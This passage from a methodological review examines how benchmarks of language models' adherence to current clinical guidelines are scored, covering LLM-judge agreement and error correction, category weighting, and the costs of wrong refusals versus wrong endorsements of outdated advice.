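| GPT-5 | ToolUniverse | 85.3 (+5.6) | 51.87 (+14.14) |
| GPT-5 | Biomni | 76.55 (−3.15) | 43.62 (+5.89) |

The largest gain was on older guidelines, but GPT-5 still got nearly half of the questions wrong. Guan and colleagues examined one failure, on follow-up after treatment for a rare stomach and bowel tumour. They argue that the system found the right Spanish guideline but that conflicting documents distracted it. A simpler explanation may be that the system found the right document but didn't read the relevant passage. The record they print contains the guideline's abstract and fragments from web searches, but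 not its full advice on follow-up. However, the record shows only previews of the results, so this is uncertain.

In *PanCanBench* (2026), a test on pancreatic cancer, web search did not significantly improve the answers of GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. With search, models sometimes left out correct information that they had included without it. For example, one model accurately described the phases of clinical trials without search but did not mention them when it could search.

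Testers should score models without search separately from products with search because their errors have different causes and remedies. Without search, a model's score depends on what it learned in training and can recall. A product with search may fail because it did not search, found the wrong version of a guideline, or misread the right one, and its score can change from one day to the next if a website changes. A model may also not use a tool it has. When Phan and Nguyen offered six models a tool for looking up the date, with reasoning off and no instruction to use it, five never used it. A test of a product should therefore record the date, whether the system searched, and whether it opened the guideline named in the answer key.

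## Scoring written recommendations

A model's written answer to an open clinical question can be partly right. For example, it may recommend the new drug but keep the old age limit. A single right-or-wrong mark would hide either the outdated limit or the correct change of drug. Zeng and colleagues therefore score each written answer in ChronoEvo, their benchmark of 1,709 real guideline changes, on five separate yes-or-no outcomes. Another language model does the scoring, and its mistakes can distort the results, especially for the rarer outcomes.

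### What the model sees before it answers

ChronoEvo presents each change under three conditions, which differ in how much guideline text the model gets.

| Condition | What the model sees | What it has to write |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | The clinical topic | The recommendation under current guidance |
| Prior-only | The topic, plus the earlier recommendation and its year | The recommendation under current guidance |
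| Full-evidence | The topic, the earlier recommendation and its year, plus supporting text from the updated guideline and its year | An updated version of the earlier recommendation |

Closed-book answers depend on what the model learned in training. The prior-only condition resembles a question from a doctor who remembers an old rule, because the model has to supply the correction itself. In the full-evidence condition, the prompt already contains the update, and the model only has to use it properly.

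The scores below all come from the full-evidence condition, where a model that keeps an outdated age limit may have copied it from the prompt. These scores therefore can't show whether models retain outdated advice from training.

*HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) varied the evidence in a similar way for 81 yes-or-no health questions. GPT-4o answered 77.5% correctly with no document, 97.5% with a correct document and 64.5% with an incorrect one. When it saw both documents, it scored 94.5% if the correct one came first and 81.1% if it came last. ChronoEvo gives the year of each text, which should make the conflict easier to resolve, but it would still be worth checking whether models do better when the update comes before the old recommendation.

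### Scoring one answer on five outcomes

In 2017, American advice on shingles vaccination changed to include a new vaccine and a younger age group. Hales, Harpaz and colleagues (2014), in *Update on Recommendations for Use of Herpes Zoster Vaccine*, report that the US advisory committee on vaccines had recommended the vaccine Zostavax from the age of 60. In 2011 the committee declined to extend this to people in their fifties, although regulators had approved the vaccine for them. In October 2017 it recommended a new recombinant vaccine, Shingrix, for adults aged 50 and over with normally functioning immune systems, according to Dooling, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Recommendations of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices*.

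Suppose a test treats the 2017 recommendation as the update, and a model writes: "Offer the recombinant shingles vaccine to adults with healthy immune systems from the age of 60." This answer combines the new vaccine with the old age limit.

| Outcome | What the judge asks | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Does the answer reflect the direction or meaning of the change? | Yes | It switches to the new vaccine. |
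| Clinical correctness | Is it clinically consistent with the updated recommendation? | No | It leaves out people aged 50 to 59. |
| Full incorporation | Does it include every clinically important part of the change? | No | The new age limit is missing. |
| Outdated-content retention | Does it wrongly keep guidance that the update replaced? | Yes | It keeps the limit of 60. |
| Mixing old and new | Does it combine incompatible parts of the two versions? | Yes | It applies the old limit to the new vaccine. |

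Clinical correctness is the most debatable of these scores, because the answer is good advice for a 65-year-old patient and a lenient grader might pass it.

If the model had written 50 but left out the condition about the immune system, it would still have failed on full incorporation but retained nothing outdated. Repeating the old recommendation word for word would have counted as retaining outdated content, but not as mixing the versions.

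Zeng and colleagues also measured how many words each answer shared with the updated recommendation, but this measure can't replace the five outcomes. The invented answer is wrong, yet it shares 15 of its 16 words with a correct version that ends in "50". On the real data, Zeng and colleagues most closely studied a small model, Qwen3-4B. For 90.2% of changes, its answer was closer in wording to the update than the old recommendation was, but the model fully incorporated only 58.5% of changes.

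### Results for 14 models

| Model | Recognition (%) | Clinically correct (%) | Fully incorporated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0 | 91.6 | 77.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 97.1 | 91.0 | 76.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2 | 89.2 | 75.9 |
| Phi-4 | 93.9 | 84.6 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.0 | 83.0 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 91.3 | 82.4 | 62.3 |
| MedGemma-27B | 94.1 | 82.6 | 60.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1 | 84.1 | 59.6 |
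| Qwen3-4B | 90.8 | 80.2 | 58.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 89.8 | 78.0 | 58.2 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 91.9 | 80.7 | 57.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 92.5 | 86.0 | 55.1 |
| MedGemma-4B | 88.9 | 81.9 | 53.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4 | 74.0 | 50.7 |

Zeng and colleagues emphasise the gap between recognition and full incorporation, which was 32.3 percentage points for Qwen3-4B and 20.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model. Some gap is almost inevitable, because an answer that includes every part of a change also reflects its direction, so the gap's size is more informative than its existence. Larger models in the same family generally scored higher on both outcomes, but the gap did not shrink significantly in any family.

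Full incorporation is a demanding standard, and the task may have made it harder to meet. Models were prompted for a direct and concise recommendation but penalised for omitting any clinically important detail. The odds of full incorporation roughly halved with each standard-deviation increase in the length of the updated recommendation. Gemma-3-12B had the highest clinical correctness of the 11 models outside the GPT-5.6 family but the third-lowest full incorporation overall, which is consistent with sound but brief answers.

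The supporting text shown to the models may also have lacked some of the details in the updated recommendations. GPT-5 checked each updated recommendation against the full guideline, but the paper describes no check that the supporting text was complete.

An incomplete answer can still be clinically correct. The two physicians who assessed 300 of the answers judged 144 of them incomplete, and 83 of those were clinically correct while 61 were incorrect. Clinical correctness is therefore a closer equivalent to the adherence rate of a yes-or-no test than full incorporation is.

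### Outdated content and the stronger instruction

Qwen3-4B retained outdated content in 5.9% of its answers and mixed old and new content in 4.5%. The comparison of 14 models does not include either outcome.

Retaining outdated content explains only a small part of the failures. Of Qwen3-4B's 1,709 answers, about 709 did not fully incorporate the change, and about 101 kept something outdated. Even if all 101 were among the 709, they would make up only about one in seven of the incomplete answers. Many of the others left something out or got the strength of the recommendation or the patient group wrong.

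Zeng and colleagues then told Qwen3-4B explicitly to give the updated evidence priority over the earlier recommendation, without adding any clinical information.

| Outcome | Standard prompt (%) | Stronger prompt (%) | Change in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 90.8 | 91.7 | +0.9 (−0.4 to +2.3) |
| Clinical correctness | 80.2 | 82.6 | +2.4 (+0.7 to +4.0) |
| Full incorporation | 58.5 | 59.3 | +0.8 (−1.1 to +2.7) |
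| Outdated-content retention | 5.9 | 4.3 | −1.6 (−2.6 to −0.6) |
| Mixing old and new | 4.5 | 2.7 | −1.8 (−2.7 to −0.9) |

The instruction reduced outdated content and made more answers clinically correct, but it did not detectably improve full incorporation. Even if every answer that stopped retaining outdated content had become fully correct and complete, full incorporation would have risen by only 1.6 points, which is within the confidence interval. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether the corrected answers were complete or had some other fault.

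Retention is the closest of the five outcomes to a failure to reject old advice. But as with the multiple-choice questions, a model can avoid old advice without rejecting it, so the share of answers without outdated content (94.1%) is not a rejection rate.

### Recognising a recommendation and using it in conversation

Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested written answers on a much larger scale in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*. Their benchmark, CPGBench, covers 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines published since 2015. For each recommendation, the model DeepSeek-R1 wrote a conversation in which a doctor applies the recommendation to a patient. They used these conversations for two tasks.

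In the detection task, the model reads the whole conversation and lists the guideline recommendations in it and the guidelines' titles. In the adherence task, the conversation stops just before the doctor applies the recommendation, and the model writes the next reply with no further instructions. The model gets credit if its reply contains the recommendation.

The eight models detected 71.1% to 89.6% of the recommendations but adhered to only 21.8% to 63.2%. They named the right guideline for 3.6% to 29.7%. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest detection rate, perhaps partly because it had written the conversations, but GPT-5 had the highest adherence rate. On 6,632 recommendations where a mistake could quickly cause severe harm, every model had a higher detection rate and a lower adherence rate than it did overall.

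Tan and colleagues describe the difference between detection and adherence scores as a gap between knowing and doing, but detection is mostly a reading task. The recommendation is already in the text, so a model could detect it without having learned the guideline. A model also isn't penalized for listing extra recommendations, so it would score well by listing every piece of advice in the conversation. In the adherence task, a sensible reply can score zero if the model asks the patient another question first.

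The scoring rules for adherence were lenient, which matters when measuring whether models reject outdated advice. If a guideline recommended against a treatment, a reply that never mentioned the treatment counted as adherent, just like one that rejected it. In another case, the guideline recommended tebentafusp, an immunotherapy for an eye cancer, and GPT-4o got credit for saying only that newer treatments such as immunotherapy might be an option.

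CPGBench's adherence rates are nevertheless lower than most of ChronoEvo's scores for full incorporation, probably mainly because ChronoEvo gives models the updated evidence, while in CPGBench they must recall the recommendation and recognise that it applies. CPGBench also has no outdated counterparts to its recommendations, so it has no measure comparable to a rejection rate.

### How far the LLM judge agrees with clinicians

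An *LLM judge* is a language model that grades another model's written answers. GPT-5 was the main judge for ChronoEvo. Its input included the old recommendation, the evidence, the updated recommendation and the answer being graded, but not which of the 12 kinds of change was involved.

The two physicians, an orthopaedic surgeon and a cardiac surgeon, graded the 300 answers independently and without seeing GPT-5's scores, then settled their disagreements by discussion. GPT-5.6 Sol regraded all 1,709 of Qwen3-4B's answers. In the table below, brackets show Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance.

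| Outcome | Between the two clinicians | GPT-5 and the clinicians' final verdict | GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 96.3% (0.683) | 99.0% (0.933) | 94.5% (0.566) |
| Clinical correctness | 86.0% (0.644) | 89.7% (0.698) | 90.0% (0.699) |
| Full incorporation | 88.0% (0.760) | 85.3% (0.705) | 88.5% (0.758) |
| Outdated-content retention | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
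| Mixing old and new | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

The clinicians' ratings support GPT-5's scores for the first three outcomes, though GPT-5 recorded full incorporation more often than the clinicians did (57.3% against 52.0%). Nobody checked GPT-5's scores for outdated-content retention, the outcome closest to measuring whether models reject outdated recommendations.

The last column seems odd at first, because the two judges agreed more often on recognition than on full incorporation but have a much lower kappa for it. The formula explains this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*꜀ is the agreement expected by chance, then:

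κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*꜀) ÷ (1 − *p*꜀)

When nearly all labels are positive, two judges who answer yes at random at that rate will usually agree. The published figures imply a chance agreement of about 87% for recognition and just over half for full incorporation. For recognition, judges can therefore beat chance by at most 13 points, and a few disagreements remove much of that margin.

Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, give an example from veterinary medicine. Two examiners assessed the left eyes of 60 dogs and agreed on 53 (88%), passing 52 for breeding and failing one. Their kappa was 0.18. When Kowalska and colleagues changed the data so that the examiners agreed on 27 passes and 26 failures, agreement was still 88%, but kappa rose to 0.77.

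They suggest also reporting agreement separately for each label, which helps to show whether a low kappa is misleading. In the original data, agreement was 94% for passes but only 22% for failures, so the low kappa did reflect a real problem with the rare label.

In an even more extreme case from CPGBench, two groups of clinicians gave identical scores to 97% of conversations when asked whether the recommendation was present. Kappa was still −0.01 because nearly every score was positive.

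Tan and colleagues report a kappa of 0.70 for adherence between human graders and their judge, GPT-4o, but it includes only the answers that the humans scored 0 or 1. The humans gave 0.5 to about 44% of answers, those that were partly right, like the one with the new vaccine and the old age limit. GPT-4o marked 57% of these as failures and 43% as passes, and the kappa does not show how well it handles them.

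### Why the two kinds of judge error matter separately

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that kappa is the wrong measure for choosing a judge, because it changes with how common each label is. They recommend two rates that do not:

- *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the judge identifies.
- *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that it correctly clears.

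Their average is the judge's balanced accuracy, calculated like the balanced score for yes-or-no tests. Plain accuracy would be a poor measure for retention, because a judge that never reported outdated content would still agree with GPT-5 on 94% of Qwen3-4B's answers.

In one of the paper's examples, 83 of 1,000 items are true violations. Judge A has a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.85, and Judge B has 0.57 and 0.92. Judge B is more accurate overall (90% against 85%), but Judge A has the better balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75), so it is better at telling violations from other items. Judge A flags 196 items and Judge B flags 116. Judge B's raw count is therefore closer to the true 83, and Judge A is the better choice only if someone corrects for its false alarms.

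For full incorporation, we can calculate GPT-5's sensitivity and specificity from the published totals. The clinicians passed 156 of the 300 answers, GPT-5 passed 172, and the two agreed on 256. GPT-5 must therefore have passed 142 of the 156 answers that the clinicians passed, for a sensitivity of 0.91, and 30 of the 144 that they judged incomplete (about one in five), for a specificity of 0.79.

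### Correcting an observed rate

Some of the cases a judge reports are real and some are false alarms. The observed rate is the sum of the two:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same correction. The formula requires a judge that does better than chance, since otherwise the denominator is zero or negative.

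GPT-5's error rates for retention are unknown, so any correction has to assume them. If sensitivity were 0.90 and specificity 0.97, the corrected value of the observed 5.9% would be (0.059 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.029 ÷ 0.87, or about 3.3%.

The counts show why the correction is so large. If 57 of the 1,709 answers actually kept outdated content, the judge would catch about 51 of them and wrongly flag about 50 (3%) of the other 1,652. About half of its 101 reports would be false alarms, even though it judged 97% of the sound answers correctly. Lee and colleagues point out that raw judge scores overstate low true rates and understate high ones.

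Different assumptions give quite different results, including for the effect of the stronger prompt.

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Standard prompt (observed 5.9%) | Stronger prompt (observed 4.3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 5.5% | 3.7% |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 3.3% | 1.5% |
| 0.90 | 0.96 | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| 0.70 | 0.97 | 4.3% | 1.9% |

If specificity was the same for both prompts, it can't be much below 0.957, because false alarms alone would then exceed the observed 4.3%. Within the remaining range, the stronger prompt may have removed from a third to more than four-fifths of the outdated content, whereas the raw figures give a reduction of about a quarter.

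### How many answers clinicians would need to check

Clinicians could grade a sample of answers for retention, so that measured error rates replace the assumed ones. The confidence interval should then include the uncertainty in those measurements, using the formula from Lee and colleagues. If clinicians graded 300 random answers and found the error rates assumed above, the corrected rate would be 3.3%, plus or minus about 2.6 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty would come from the estimate of specificity, even though 290 of the 300 answers would contribute to it.

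Using the clinicians' labels alone, without the judge, would give a more precise estimate. If the clinicians found outdated content in 10 of the 300 answers, the estimate would again be 3.3%, but plus or minus about 2.0 points. Lee and colleagues found something similar when they tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on which of two models gave the better answer. None was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than one based on the human labels alone.

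A better plan for a rare outcome would be to have clinicians check all 101 answers that GPT-5 flagged, plus a random sample of the others. They could then count how many flagged answers were real cases and estimate how many cases GPT-5 missed. Most true cases should be among the flagged answers, so this plan would make the best use of the clinicians' time.

The clinicians' sample has to be random within each group because a judge may have biases that nobody has thought to look for. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives a constructed example in which a student tests whether a plain-writing mode improves a model's answers. The judge favours long answers and the plain-writing mode shortens them, so the judge's scores show a tie. A random sample of human grades can correct for this, even if the student never discovers the cause. A judge of full incorporation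 could have the same bias, since longer answers have more room for every detail.

Clinicians can also mislabel answers. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that errors in human labels distort the judge's estimated sensitivity and specificity, and therefore the corrected rate. ChronoEvo's two clinicians initially disagreed on full incorporation for 12% of answers, so some of GPT-5's apparent errors may have been the clinicians' mistakes.

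### Comparing models with the same correction

Correcting the table of models for GPT-5's measured error rates on full incorporation would lower Qwen3-4B's score from 58.5% to about 54% and raise GPT-5.6 Sol's from 77.9% to about 81%. The gap would grow from 19 points to almost 28. But this assumes that GPT-5 errs at the same rates when grading both models, which nobody has checked. It might grade GPT-5.6 Sol more leniently because both come from the same company, or it might miss more errors in fluent answers.

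Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly this assumption can fail. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. But the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and its raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

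Using separate human labels for each model, Fiedler correctly found that Gemma was ahead, but still overestimated its lead, at about 14 points. The method, PPI++, starts from the human-graded rate and adjusts it according to how the judge's scores on all the answers differ from its scores on the graded sample. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with confidence intervals, and making weaker claims when the judge is poor or its error rates differ between models. For ChronoEvo, that would mean having clinicians grade answers from GPT-5.6 Sol as well as Qwen3-4B, and grade them for outdated content.

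## How weighting changes the overall score

Even if graders make no mistakes, a benchmark's overall score depends on how much each question counts. Two models can swap ranks when testers change the weights, even if their answers stay the same. DriftMedQA's published averages give the most weight to the kinds of edit with the most pairs. Its balanced score also includes an assumption about how often doctors encounter outdated advice and how much harm it does.

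### Two ways to average the categories

Suppose a test has *K* categories and *N* items, with *n*ₖ items in category *k*, and a model's accuracy in that category is *a*ₖ. The *sample-weighted average* counts each category in proportion to its number of items:

sample-weighted average = Σ *n*ₖ*a*ₖ ÷ *N*

This is the same as the accuracy over all the items pooled together. The *equal-category average* gives every category the same weight, whatever its size:

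equal-category average = Σ *a*ₖ ÷ *K*

Wu and colleagues report sample-weighted averages over their five kinds of edit, so the 53 pairs on recommendation intensity count 2.4 times as much as the 22 on clinical context. Infectious disease has 129 of the 195 pairs and accounts for two-thirds of the score. These counts reflect which recommendations the researchers chose and how they altered them, not what doctors need. Diabetes is far more common than HIV in most countries, but chronic disease has only half as many pairs as infectious disease. Recommendation intensity, the largest category, also contains some of the most doubtful alterations.

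Each of the eleven settings has the same number of scenarios, so the neutral setting makes up only 9% of the overall score. The six habits of thought, such as self-diagnosis, make up 55%, and the four social circumstances make up 36%.

### How the average can change the ranking

The table uses DriftMedQA's real numbers of pairs and invented accuracies for two models.

| Kind of edit | Pairs | Model A | Model B |
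|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical context | 22 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Diagnostic threshold | 42 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Implementation | 32 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Recommendation intensity | 53 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Treatment modality | 46 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| **Sample-weighted average** | 195 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| **Equal-category average** | | 0.74 | 0.70 |

Model A's sample-weighted average is (22 × 0.9 + 42 × 0.6 + 32 × 0.9 + 53 × 0.6 + 46 × 0.7) ÷ 195, or 137.8 ÷ 195. Model B's is 140.6 ÷ 195. Model B leads on this average because its two strong categories are large, but model A leads when all five categories count equally. With the same accuracies, ten more pairs on clinical context or implementation would have put model A ahead on both averages.

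The sample-weighted average shows which model got more of these questions right. The equal-category average removes the effect of category size, but it depends on how the designers divided the categories. For example, DriftMedQA has one category for changes to the patient group, while ChronoEvo separates expansions from restrictions, so these changes would count twice in an equal-category average. With equal weights, a few badly written pairs in a small category can also move the overall score, and small categories already have the least certain results.

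The conflict ratio leaves out pairs in which the model endorses neither version, so the overall ratio depends on whether categories are weighted by all their pairs or only by the pairs that count toward the ratio. Suppose two categories have 50 pairs each. In the first, a model endorses at least one version in 10 pairs and both versions in 8, for a ratio of 0.8. In the second, it endorses at least one version in all 50 pairs and both in 10, for a ratio of 0.2. Weighting the two ratios by the total number of pairs gives 0.5, but pooling the counts gives 18 ÷ 60, or 0.3. Wu and colleagues report a weighted average of the category ratios without stating which counts they used as weights.

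The reported conflict ratio, averaged over the models, was highest for implementation (0.55) and treatment modality (0.53). Implementation has only 16% of the pairs, so weighting by pairs gives one of the two worst categories less influence than equal weights would.

### The balanced score is also a weighting

The balanced score, which averages the adherence and rejection rates, treats current and outdated advice as equally common. If instead a share *q* of the advice that users ask about is outdated, a model's expected accuracy is:

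accuracy = (1 − *q*) × adherence rate + *q* × rejection rate

If 5% of queries carried outdated advice, GPT-4o's accuracy would be 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.395, or about 0.87, compared with its balanced score of 0.65. Qwen2.5-72B would score higher, at about 0.89, because it endorses slightly more of the current advice and its poor rejection rate would have little effect on its score. GPT-4o would score higher only if more than about 15% of queries carried outdated advice.

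Neither figure is impressive, however, because a model that always says yes would score 0.95. When outdated advice is rare, plain accuracy rewards a model for endorsing everything. A useful score also has to include the cost of each kind of error. If wrongly endorsing outdated advice is *r* times as costly as wrongly refusing current advice, the average cost per query is:

cost = (1 − *q*) × (1 − adherence rate) + *r* × *q* × (1 − rejection rate)

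The next table applies this to 1,000 queries, of which 50 contain outdated advice. A wrong refusal has a weight of 1. Ministral-8B's figures assume an adherence rate of 0.40, the highest rate consistent with its published scores.

| Model | Wrong refusals | Wrong endorsements | Cost if *r* = 1 | Cost if *r* = 10 | Cost if *r* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | 30 | 125 | 398 | 1,003 |
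| Qwen2.5-72B | 76 | 36 | 112 | 437 | 1,159 |
| Ministral-8B, at best | 570 | 10 | 580 | 670 | 870 |
| Always yes | 0 | 50 | 50 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Always no | 950 | 0 | 950 | 950 | 950 |

GPT-4o has a lower weighted error than Qwen2.5-72B once a wrong endorsement counts more than about 3.2 times as much as a wrong refusal. It has a lower weighted error than always saying yes once the ratio, *r*, passes about 4.8. Always saying yes is equivalent to a doctor following all the advice unchecked, so when *r* is below 4.8, checking the advice with GPT-4o would do more harm than good. Qwen2.5-72B does not have the lowest weighted error at any value of *r*. If *r* is very high, Ministral-8B's many refusals could become worthwhile.

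The balanced score ranks models correctly when the two error rates have equal weight in the formula, which happens when *r* = (1 − *q*) ÷ *q*. If half of all queries carry outdated advice, the two errors must be equally harmful. If 5% do, a wrong endorsement must be 19 times as harmful as a wrong refusal. The balanced score may therefore suit someone who believes that outdated advice is rare but extremely dangerous to accept.

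The 5% is an assumption. *MedRedFlag* collected more than 1,100 health questions from Reddit that contained false assumptions, so people do ask such questions. But the questions were selected for that reason, so they can't show how common such questions are. The calculation also assumes that models would reject genuine outdated advice as often as they rejected DriftMedQA's altered recommendations, which may not be true.

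### How additions lower ChronoEvo's retention rate

An average can also include items on which the error being measured is barely possible. ChronoEvo's 541 additions, for example, do not replace any earlier recommendation. Zeng and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B retained outdated content in 3.0% of its answers about additions, compared with 10.7% for changes in strength or certainty, 10.6% for expansions of the patient group, and 9.2% for restrictions.

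Because additions make up almost a third of the benchmark, they lower the overall rate from just over 7% to 5.9%. If a later version of ChronoEvo contained twice as many additions, Qwen3-4B's overall rate would fall to about 5.2% without any improvement in the model.

Text length and the time between guidelines do not seem to explain the difference between kinds of change. After Zeng and colleagues adjusted for both, and for the similarity of the two recommendations, the odds of retaining outdated content were still 4.4 times as high for changes in strength or certainty as for additions (95% confidence interval 1.84 to 10.54). The interval is wide because the rates correspond to only about 16 answers in each of the two groups.

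The rate for additions is unexpectedly above zero. In some of those 16 answers, Qwen3-4B may have repeated older advice on a related point. The others may be false alarms by GPT-5, the judge. If all 16 were false alarms, GPT-5's specificity on additions would be about 0.97, the same as in the earlier worked correction.

Weighting causes a similar problem for full incorporation. Qwen3-4B fully incorporated 58.5% of changes overall, but only 41.1% of replacements, in which new guidance takes the place of old guidance on the same matter. It recognised 94.5% of replacements. They are the clearest case of one recommendation superseding another, but the 73 replacements make up only 4% of the overall score. Taken together, the differences among the 12 kinds of change were not statistically significant, so the figure for replacements is only a reason to examine them more closely.

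Keeping a group of questions separate avoids this dilution. Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, tested seven of Google's Gemini models on patient scenarios drawn from BMJ Best Practice, a clinical reference work. Web search raised adherence to recommended care by an average of 0.8 percentage points on 3,200 general scenarios, and by 4.6 points on a separate set of 630 about recently changed guidance. Pooling all 3,830 scenarios would have given a gain of about 1.4 points and hidden how much more search helped when the guidance was new.

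### Choosing weights by use or by harm

Testers can choose among at least four kinds of weight, depending on what they want to know.

| Weight | What the average estimates | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of items | Accuracy on this set of questions | Nothing further | Reflects what the designers happened to write |
| Equal categories | Average accuracy across kinds of change | A sensible list of categories | Changes if someone splits or merges categories |
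| Query frequency | Accuracy on the questions that users ask | Records of real questions | Gives little weight to rare but dangerous errors |
| Clinical harm | Performance where errors matter most | Clinicians' ratings of severity | Depends on judgement and on the patient |

Users differ in how often they ask about each topic, so an HIV clinic and a diabetes clinic would need different weights for the same test. Neither could get those weights from the number of pairs in DriftMedQA. How often guidelines change is easier to measure, and ChronoEvo provides a rough estimate, but guideline committees may often change advice that doctors seldom ask about.

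Weights can also combine frequency and harm. If *f*ₖ is the share of queries in category *k* and *h*ₖ is the average harm from an error there, the expected harm per query is Σ *f*ₖ*h*ₖ(1 − *a*ₖ). A rare error can then count as much as a common one if it is harmful enough.

In *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) used harm weights in a test with 2,069 open questions and 30 criteria. A committee that included seven senior clinicians weighted each criterion from 1 to 5 based on clinical risk and effect on decisions. Each question's score counts in proportion to the weight of its criterion. The six models' average score was 13.3% lower on high-risk questions (weights 4 and 5) than on the rest, and an unweighted average would partly hide this difference.

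A criterion's influence on the overall score depends on its number of questions as well as the committee's weight, because the formula applies the weight to every question. A criterion with a weight of 5 and 20 questions has the same influence as one with a weight of 1 and 100 questions. Wang and colleagues state that the most dangerous matters have three to five times the influence of minor ones, but this holds only if the criteria have similar numbers of questions. To remove the effect of question counts, they would have to average the question scores within each criterion before applying the weights.

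For the NOHARM benchmark, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025, *First, do NOHARM*) had specialists rate the severity of harm for 4,249 possible actions in cases based on real requests for a specialist's advice. The ratings cover the harm of taking an inappropriate action and of omitting an appropriate one, and severe errors count more than mild ones. This suits guideline tests well, because a changed threshold may be trivial for one patient and vital for another.

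The NOHARM results also suggest that refusals should not be treated as harmless. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the AI systems' severe errors. A hypothetical policy of doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, compared with 24.6% for the worst system tested. A very high value of *r* therefore needs a clinical justification. However, NOHARM does not provide a value for *r*, because omissions may account for most severe errors simply by being more common.

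Scoring rules can contain harm weights that nobody chose deliberately. Bergamaschi and colleagues grade each answer on a four-point scale, from a major deviation to an acceptable plan, but their adherence rate counts only the top grade. A plan that omits routine monitoring therefore lowers adherence as much as one that includes a contraindicated drug. They publish how many answers received each grade, so readers can apply other weights. Major deviations were below 1% in every configuration. They also note that scoring rules based on a list of required actions penalise omissions more than unnecessary tests or referrals, so a model can gain points by recommending everything on the list.

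### Reporting categories and fixing the weights in advance

Either of the two invented models can score higher overall, depending on which sensible weights are used. The third row below takes its weights from the mix of real changes in ChronoEvo. Changes of patient group are matched to ChronoEvo's "clinical context" category, monitoring to "implementation", strength to "intensity", and replacements to "treatment modality". The match is rough and leaves out several of ChronoEvo's categories. The fourth row uses invented harm ratings of 3, 5, 1, 2 and 5. The middle column lists the weights as whole percentages, in the same order as the five kinds of edit above.

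| Basis for the weights | Weights (%) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriftMedQA's pairs | 11, 22, 16, 27, 24 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Equal categories | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Changes in real guidelines | 29, 20, 13, 26, 13 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Invented harm ratings | 19, 31, 6, 13, 31 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

Someone who saw the results first could choose an average that looks reasonable and puts a favoured model first. Testers should therefore set the main weights, and give their reasons for them, before running any models. This matters especially when a company tests its own product. The first affiliation listed on Wang and colleagues' paper is Medlinker, a Chinese company whose model, MedGPT, came first with an overall score 15.3% higher than the runner-up's. MedGPT led at all five levels of risk, so it would have come first however those levels were weighted. But its lead was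 larger on the high-risk questions, so the risk weights increased its overall margin.

Testers should also publish the adherence rate, the rejection rate and the number of items for every category. Readers could then apply their own weights and check whether one model leads throughout. Wu and colleagues show DriftMedQA's category rates only on charts, so readers can recalculate the averages only approximately. They report only overall results for their experiments with retrieval and further training, so readers can't tell whether those methods helped with all five categories of edit or mainly the largest ones.

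Test designers don't have to make the number of items match the weights. Bergamaschi and colleagues drew 800 scenarios from each of four clinical categories, which makes the sample-weighted and equal-category averages identical. Designers can also measure a rare but important category more precisely by including extra items from it, then give each of those items less weight in the overall average. Zeng and colleagues included extra items in this way, adding 20 replacements to the answers that clinicians checked. They did not reweight the answers to match the full benchmark, so they rightly describe the resulting percentages as applying only to that sample.

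## Testing whether a difference between models is real

One model may outscore another only through luck in the choice of questions. A different set of recommendations from the same guidelines would have produced slightly different scores, and a lead of a few points might have disappeared. A significance test estimates whether a lead is larger than this kind of luck would usually produce. DriftMedQA's 4,290 scenarios come from only 195 recommendations, so a test that counts every scenario as separate evidence will overstate the evidence for a difference.

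### Standard errors, confidence intervals and p-values

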